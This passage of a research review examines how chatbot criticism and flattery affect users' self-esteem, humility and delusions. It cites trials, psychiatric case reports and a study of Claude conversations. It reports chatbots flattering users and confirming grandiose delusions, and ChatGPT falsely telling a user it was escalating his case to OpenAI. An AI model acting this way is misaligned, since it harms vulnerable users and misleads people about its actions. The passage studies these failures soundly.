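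Hall and Hart interpret the longer answers as a sign that people were thinking harder. They may have been, but people whose chatbot took their partner's side also had more to argue against. As Lee points out, the experiment measured how much people felt they had learned and how much they wrote, not whether they made better decisions. Each person also had only one conversation.

A critical chatbot can influence people even if they dislike it. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased, yet their attitudes became less extreme. Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two experiments in which 1,035 American adults chatted about subjects such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One chatbot argued against them firmly and directly, another did so while accepting other views and asking questions, and a third discussed something non-political. People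 who heard counterarguments held less extreme views afterwards than those who did not. These chatbots challenged political views, though, and people may respond differently to criticism of their character.

### The same criticism from an AI or a person

People might find criticism from an AI easier to bear because no other person is watching them fail, but they might also find it easier to ignore. In Kluger and DeNisi's review, feedback from a computer had an average effect of 0.41, compared with 0.23 for other feedback, which gives some support to the idea that computers are a good source of criticism. But the computers in those studies were much simpler than chatbots and typically gave people scores or correct answers. A chatbot can write "I think you avoid responsibility", which is more like criticism from a person and more likely to turn someone's attention to themselves.

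Criticism from an AI can still hurt. Li and colleagues cite research in which criticism from AI tools that rate faces led to a more negative self-concept and to self-objectification, or seeing oneself mainly as an object for others to look at. Under Kluger and DeNisi's theory, such criticism would be expected to cause problems because it is about the person and leaves little to work on. Someone given a low score for the shape of their jaw, for example, has no sensible next step.

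Li and colleagues also cite a workplace study as evidence that AI criticism can lower employees' positive self-concept. The study compared negative feedback from AI with negative feedback from a leader. A leader can refuse someone a promotion, so an employee who feels worse after a leader's criticism may be worrying about the consequences. To isolate the effect of the source, an experiment would have to give the AI's judgement the same consequences as the leader's.

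The best evidence on labels comes from an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues attributed the same reply to an AI or a person and found that the label did not significantly change its influence. The result is also relevant to criticism because the researchers compared approving replies with disapproving ones. If people had discounted disapproval when they thought it came from an AI, the difference between the effects of the two kinds of reply should have been smaller under the AI label. Varying the tone between warm and machine-like also made no significant difference to a reply's influence, although The Decoder reports that tone had a moderate effect on people's moral trust in the AI. However, the participants were judging their behaviour in an imagined dispute, and the researchers did not measure shame or self-esteem.

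In other research, labelling a partner as a chatbot or a human affected some reactions but not others. Folk, Yu and Dunn, in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, had 801 people share good news with a partner whose replies varied in supportiveness. How people felt afterwards depended on how supportive the reply was, but not on whether they believed the partner was a chatbot or a human. By contrast, Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that people told a chatbot more about themselves, and found it more supportive, when they thought it was a person.

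Neither experiment was about criticism, but the second shows why a test of criticism needs a neutral comparison. If people feel better whenever they believe they are talking to a human, this could hide the harm that human criticism does. The harm from each source is the drop it causes:

extra harm from a human critic = (neutral comment − criticism, labelled human) − (neutral comment − criticism, labelled AI)

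Suppose people rated their self-esteem from 1 to 7 after reading one of four comments. These numbers are invented:

| Supposed source | After a neutral comment | After criticism | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.2 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Human | 5.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

Human criticism lowered people's self-esteem by 0.3 points more than chatbot criticism did. Comparing only the criticised groups would suggest the opposite, because self-esteem was slightly higher after human criticism (4.8) than after chatbot criticism (4.7).

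The experiment should also measure how much people revise in response to the criticism. If criticism from an AI hurt less and people revised just as much, the AI would be the better critic, but if they revised less, they might not have taken the criticism seriously.

### Criticism that people can check and use

After revising their cover letters, participants in the experiment by Yang and colleagues explained why they had followed or ignored the feedback. The most common reason, given by 28%, was the feedback's quality, such as whether it was fair or constructive. People who had received the positive summary gave this reason much more often (30 of 74) than those who had not (8 of 63), although the researchers did not test the difference.

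Some participants said that the specificity or tone of feedback affected whether they followed it. One participant skipped the feedback that was "too generic" and followed the rest. A participant who "completely ignored the rudest parts" rejected the complaint that the letter was too casual, but added more specific figures about their social media results. The complaint may have been wrong, but people can also reject a correct point because of how it is worded. These are participants' own accounts of their reasons, so they suggest what to test but cannot show what works.

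Evidence helps people decide whether to accept or reject a criticism. Excerpts from their own conversations helped some ASPECT users see something they had missed and helped others show that the AI had misread them. Users who ask a chatbot to be harsh especially need evidence, because the request may lead it to report faults that aren't there. If the chatbot quotes the sentence it is criticizing, they can check whether the fault is real.

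The examples below turn general criticism into something a user could check and act on:

| General criticism | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a careless thinker." | The second paragraph says that remote staff do less work but cites nothing. | Add a source, or say that this is your impression. |
| "Your dialogue is weak." | Both sisters use the same three expressions on page 4. | Rewrite one sister's lines so that a reader could tell who is speaking. |
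| "You can't delegate." | In three of your stories, you redid a colleague's work. | Before the next project, agree on which mistakes you will leave alone. |

The last criticism is still the least certain of the three, because the chatbot knows only the stories the user chose to tell. The specific version at least lets him see this and reply that he picked those stories because they were unusual, which would be a better answer than insisting that he is good at delegating.

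Suggesting a next step can also, in theory, protect self-efficacy, because it gives people a task they believe they can do. In the cover-letter experiment, the summaries contained suggestions and people felt more competent while revising, but their self-efficacy still tended to fall. The researchers measured it only once after the criticism, at the end of the same session, so nobody knows whether it recovered later.

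### A dialogue that made people humbler

A chatbot may be able to make people less sure of themselves without criticising them. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tested this in a randomised trial with 400 people. Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being willing to revise them. Psychologists have mostly regarded it as a stable trait, and earlier attempts to raise it, including a five-week philosophy course, had little success.

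In the dialogue, the chatbot first explained three parts of intellectual humility: knowing the limits of one's knowledge, being open to opposing views, and changing one's mind when the evidence calls for it. It then asked participants to apply these ideas to particular situations. Finally, they judged and invented situations of their own in which humility would help. At every stage, the chatbot asked questions that built on their previous answers. The control group spent the same time on an unrelated conversation.

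Everyone answered six questions about their own humility before the conversation, straight afterwards and 14 days later.

| | Humility dialogue | Unrelated conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average change straight afterwards (seven-point scale) | +0.26 | +0.07 |
| People who clearly improved | 14.5% | 4.5% |
| People who clearly declined | 1.0% | 2.5% |

The last two rows count only changes of more than about 0.78 points, which are too large to be explained by the questionnaire's ordinary measurement error. Most people in the dialogue group did not change that much. The effect, which is the difference between the two groups' average changes, was 0.19 points, and the estimate was the same two weeks later. Participants' political affiliation and personality did not detectably change the effect.

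Mahjabin and Baten call this a moderate effect, at 0.46 standard deviations straight afterwards and 0.41 at 14 days. These figures appear to compare the effect with how much people's scores changed, which was little. The 0.19-point effect is only about a quarter of the standard deviation of people's starting scores, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

The trial's main weakness is that people rated their own humility. Those in the dialogue group had just learned what a humble person would say, and may have given that answer without becoming more willing to change their minds. The result at 14 days makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since people can remember a lesson for two weeks. The control group learned nothing about humility, so the trial does not establish whether the questions helped or a short explanation would have worked as well.

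If the questions did help, one reason may be that nobody told the participants they were wrong. Kluger and DeNisi's theory is about feedback that shows people a gap between their performance and a standard, which they can close by rejecting the feedback. People who think of their own example of a time to reconsider haven't been given any criticism to reject.

Humility is also different from calibration. If a person is 90% sure of their answers and right 90% of the time, a dialogue that made them doubt themselves would make their calibration worse. Researchers could test for this by repeating Moore and Healy's exercise before and after the dialogue, asking people for ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer. The dialogue would have improved calibration if people whose ranges had missed too often gave wider ones afterwards, and people whose ranges were already about right didn't change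 them.

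## Repeated use and severe cases

Most experiments on chatbot feedback measure people immediately after one conversation. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one sycophantic conversation made people about 4 points more certain of their attitudes. Further conversations probably don't each add as much, because twelve would then add 48 points and regular users would soon be completely certain of their attitudes.

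The effect could instead fade before the next conversation, as a good mood does. People could get used to compliments and discount them. Failure and other people could also correct a chatbot's flattery. For example, the accountant may believe her story is brilliant until five magazines reject it. But the effect could build up if someone keeps returning to the same belief, as the simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' paper did. Only studies that follow people for weeks can show which of these happens.

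### Three weeks of flattery

The largest such study, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), consists of five experiments with 3,075 adults in the United States and 12,766 conversations. Every chatbot ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic one was instructed to agree with users and support their views, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side. Because GPT-4o tends to validate people even without instructions, a second step removed affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies. The neutral comparison is an improvement on the study by Cheng and colleagues, which compared approval only with disapproval.

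| Study | People | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | Rated the support they would want from an AI or from someone close | They wanted care and esteem more from people |
| 2 | 391 | Discussed a personal situation with a chatbot | The sycophantic chatbot gave more care and esteem than the neutral one |
| 3 | 592 | Did the same, then imagined discussing it with someone close | After flattery, they expected to need more effort to be understood |
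| 4 | 1,364 | Used a chatbot for three weeks, or did not | Flattered users were less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot |
| 5 | 500 | Tried three chatbots and chose one | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |

In the second study, people rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for providing "esteem", meaning validation and recognition of their strengths. They were rating what the chatbot gave them, not their own self-esteem. The two chatbots scored about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

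In the third study, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. This effect was small (0.26 standard deviations), as was the extra effort they expected (0.18 standard deviations). Both effects were larger for people thinking of a friend or relative than for those thinking of a romantic partner.

In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where flattery could cause harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The table compares the sycophantic and neutral groups.

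| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above particular people one knows | +0.11 | No (p = 0.08) |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Preferring the chatbot to close people for advice | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
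| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |

Three weeks of flattery did not detectably raise people's opinion of themselves. The p-value for the first row implies that a true increase above about 0.17 standard deviations is unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

This seems to conflict with Rathje's finding that sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves better than average. Both results could be right if Rathje compared these people with others whose self-ratings fell because their chatbot contradicted them. The conversation topics also differed. People may feel clever when told that their case for gun control is well argued, but they have less to feel proud of after describing how they let down a friend, even if the chatbot takes their side. Neither study tested what happens when people ask a chatbot to list their strengths every week.

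The flattered participants' certainty about their views did not build up either, staying level or falling slightly over the three weeks. They were more certain than participants whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral chatbot. However, participants picked a topic for each session from a list of 16, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions. The trial therefore provides little evidence about someone who discusses the same belief every night with a chatbot that retains their past conversations.

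One measure, how well people felt the chatbot understood them, did grow. It grew in both groups but started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot. By the end, participants in the sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with an average gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Participants with a narrower gap also tended to be less satisfied with their social interactions. Average satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group.

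Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judged their friends against a chatbot that understood them without effort. The chatbot's support might also have turned people against whoever they were in conflict with, but a separate experiment with 1,099 people found no increase in blame after a single conversation. Both groups in the satisfaction comparison used AI, so it doesn't show whether flattered users were less satisfied than they would have been without a chatbot.

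### Losing frank feedback

A chatbot could distort people's self-view over time without becoming any more flattering, simply by replacing people who are franker. Suppose that whenever the team leader hears how well she listens, she moves her own rating a little towards what she has heard. In the long run, her rating will settle near the average of the feedback she gets:

settled self-rating ≈ (share of feedback from people × people's rating) + (share from the chatbot × its rating)

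Her colleagues would rate her listening 2.8 out of 5, and the chatbot rates it 4.5. If half of her feedback comes from each, her self-rating settles at about 3.7. If she starts taking most of her problems to the chatbot, and only a tenth of her feedback comes from colleagues, it settles at about 4.3. Her self-rating rises even though both ratings stay the same and her listening has not improved.

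The three-week trial supports only the first part of this account. Flattered participants were more inclined to take their problems to the chatbot, and in the third study they felt less need to discuss them further. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and the researchers didn't measure how much frank feedback participants received or compare their self-ratings with other people's ratings of them. The trial therefore suggests how self-knowledge could get worse, but it doesn't show that it did.

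The account also depends on friends being frank, and many are not. A user whose friends always take her side might hear more criticism from a neutral chatbot than from them.

People seem to choose the flattering option without much encouragement. In the fifth study, participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. Those who chose to continue with the sycophantic one tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

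### Self-esteem and self-efficacy over days and weeks

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and no information about the user for a third. By the fifth day, neither kind of personalisation had changed people's general self-efficacy compared with the third group.

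All three groups used AI, so the trial cannot show whether the conversations themselves affected self-efficacy. People in two of the groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. This result is also hard to interpret without a group that did not use AI, because spending five days on difficult relationships might by itself put some people off asking for advice.

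*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included a condition without AI. Fifty-two people at a university in Singapore chatted with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes every evening for five days and kept a journal for another five days, with the order of the two periods randomized. Their self-esteem was higher after the journaling than after the chats.

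This could mean that the chats lowered self-esteem, or that journaling raised it and the chats did nothing. Ho and colleagues did not measure self-esteem at the start, so they cannot tell which. Self-esteem was also one of about ten exploratory measures, so a single difference could easily have arisen by chance. The chats ran on GPT-4o between March and June 2025, including the few days before OpenAI withdrew the model's most flattering version. Even so, the result does not support the idea that a friendly chatbot makes people like themselves more.

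Trials of chatbots designed to help people show mixed results for self-efficacy. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of six trials with adolescents and young adults, found an average gain of 0.14 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people used a chatbot as an exercise coach for up to six weeks. Weekly changes in self-efficacy were about the same whether or not the chatbot expressed empathy, but 18 participants did not finish.

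By contrast, *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* reports a large gain in self-efficacy or confidence (0.91 standard deviations) among students who used language models as personal learning aids, compared with a control group. The estimate comes from seven trials with 609 students, and the reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. If the gain is real, the most likely reason is that the aids helped students learn, since getting better at a task tends to raise self-efficacy for it, even without praise. To find out whether students' confidence matches their skill, researchers would have to test them on new problems, such as heart scans they haven't seen, and ask how sure they are of each answer.

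### When users come to believe they are exceptional

The trials followed ordinary users for a few weeks and found small average changes. In rare cases, people have ended long conversations with chatbots believing that they had made a world-changing discovery or had a special mission. Psychiatrists call a belief a delusion if it persists despite contrary evidence, and a delusion of grandeur if it is also about the person's own exceptional powers or importance.

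For nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands, according to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). It told him he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. The case is unusually well documented. Kashmir Hill profiled Brooks in The New York Times, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, then analysed his conversations with ChatGPT, which ran to over a million words.

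When Brooks realised that none of this was true, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It falsely replied that it was escalating the matter for review. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Researchers at Stanford have proposed building such filters into chatbots, but they acknowledge that privacy concerns could be an obstacle (Stanford, 2026).

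In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard describes a case that began closer to self-assessment. A man in his twenties started using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then asked it for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks, he developed severe mania. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily, but staff then gave him sedatives against his will. Seven months after leaving, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

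Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, and Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The lack of any such history makes a hidden vulnerability less likely, but people often have their first episode of mania in early adulthood, and many have no known family history. Mania also makes people talkative and full of plans, so some of his intense use of ChatGPT may have been an early symptom of the illness rather than its cause.

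In other cases, a cause besides the chatbot is easier to see. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. The chatbot seemed to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. By the time her parents took her to hospital, she had delusions of grandeur, but she also had a mild fever and hadn't slept for a week, and doctors looked extensively for a physical cause.

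Journalists and some clinicians call such cases "AI psychosis". Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. They describe this explanation as provisional. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* treats AI-induced psychosis as a proposed category, not an established illness.

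### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Case reports cannot show how common such conversations are. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, looked for them in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

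A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values or goes on to do, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 read each relevant conversation and rated it on several scales. The scale for "reality distortion potential", meaning the risk that a conversation will give the user false beliefs, had four levels:

| Level | What Claude did in the conversation |
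|---|---|
| None | Gave accurate information and corrected misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flattered the user, or let a minor factual error pass |
| Moderate | Validated questionable beliefs, or gave biased information |
| Severe | Confirmed delusional beliefs, or made up information |

The researchers call a distortion "actualised" if the conversation contains signs that it took effect. For example, a user might say that Claude opened their eyes and then describe ending a relationship because of a false belief.

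| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| User severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | 0.3% | 1 in 300 |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actualised action distortion, such as sending a message Claude wrote and regretting it | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

Many of the distortions concerned the user's self-concept, identity or abilities, though more concerned what other people were thinking. In one group of severe conversations, users said they were prophets, chosen ones or God, and Claude agreed in emphatic terms such as "CONFIRMED". The users then made larger claims and asked Claude to confirm those too. Sharma and colleagues found that users sought validation, got it and built on it in most conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential.

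The 0.076% figure is the share of conversations rated severe, and reports of it could easily mislead. The severe level includes conversations in which Claude made something up, so the figure is not the rate of delusions. It also isn't the share of users affected, because someone like Brooks might have dozens of such conversations in a month while most people have none.

The figure is also sensitive to small errors by the classifier, Claude Opus 4.5. If it wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 0.05 of the 0.076 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. On the other hand, the researchers think their rates of actualised distortion are probably too low, since people who act on bad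 advice may never go back and tell the chatbot.

The rate depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. The average across all conversations therefore understates the risk for people who mainly talk to a chatbot about their own lives.

In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that relies on such ratings would learn about users' regrets but not about false beliefs they still hold.

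### Cause and selection

Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment in conversations with more vulnerable users. This could be because chatbots harm vulnerable people most, or because people who are already becoming ill seek out a chatbot that agrees with them.

Selection alone can make delusions much more common among heavy chatbot users. Suppose that 10,000 people in a population of 100,000 are vulnerable to delusions. Each year, 2% of the vulnerable people and 0.1% of the others develop one, whether or not they use a chatbot. Half of the vulnerable people and a tenth of the others use an affirming chatbot heavily.

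| | Vulnerable people | Other people | New delusions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 5,000 | 9,000 | 109 | 0.78% |
| Everyone else | 5,000 | 81,000 | 181 | 0.21% |

In this invented example, heavy users are nearly four times as likely as other people to develop a delusion, even though the chatbot caused none of the delusions. Whatever the true figures were, a survey comparing the two groups would not show whether chatbot use caused the difference.

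Selection and causation can also happen together. A man who is becoming manic may turn to a chatbot because it agrees with him, and its agreement may then strengthen his delusion or delay his treatment. Stanford researchers looked for influence in both directions in more than 390,000 messages from 19 people's chatbot conversations. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages much better than one in which the user was the main source of the delusion. Users strongly but briefly affected what the chatbot wrote, while the chatbot's effect on users lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages also strongly influenced its later ones, which helped keep delusions going.

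This is evidence against the idea that chatbots only echo what users tell them. But the order of messages doesn't prove causation, since a worsening illness could also make a user's messages more extreme over time. Data from these 19 people also can't show how often similar users talk to a chatbot without harm.

### Designs that could tell them apart

Random assignment removes selection, because vulnerable people are equally likely to get either chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues used random assignment and found that the main effects of flattery were no stronger among people with weaker social ties or more prior trust in AI advice. However, they didn't specifically recruit people at risk of psychosis, and their trial was far too small to study delusions. If 1 in 10,000 people would develop a delusion with a neutral chatbot and 2 in 10,000 with a sycophantic one, a trial would need about 235,000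 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also be unethical to give vulnerable people a chatbot that researchers expect to harm them.

A company could run an ethical version at that scale by introducing a less sycophantic model to a random half of its users a few months before the rest. Everyone would eventually get the safer model, and any difference between the halves in the meantime would be due to the model. To detect delusions reliably, researchers would need users' consent to follow them up through questionnaires or health records, because chat logs don't cover people after they stop chatting.

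Without randomisation, researchers could recruit people before they start using a chatbot heavily and measure their beliefs, sleep and mental health every week. If delusions usually came before heavy use, selection would be the better explanation. The reverse order would suggest that the chatbot contributed, although weekly questionnaires could miss the first days of a manic episode.

Tests with simulated or scripted users are much faster. Developers can send the same delusional messages to two models, or to one model with and without an added instruction, and any consistent difference in the replies must come from what they changed. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared models this way, counting how often their emotional validation came with confirmation of a delusion or encouragement of harm. In delusional conversations, this happened in 73% to 81% of the open-source models' validating replies,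 compared with 28% to 38% in matched conversations about distress alone. For the two proprietary models, it was under 5% in both kinds of conversation.

Such tests can show that a change makes a chatbot less likely to confirm a delusion, which is a good reason to make the change. But they cannot measure how many people it would protect from delusions, because a real user might listen to the more careful chatbot and phone a friend, or might switch to a chatbot that agrees.
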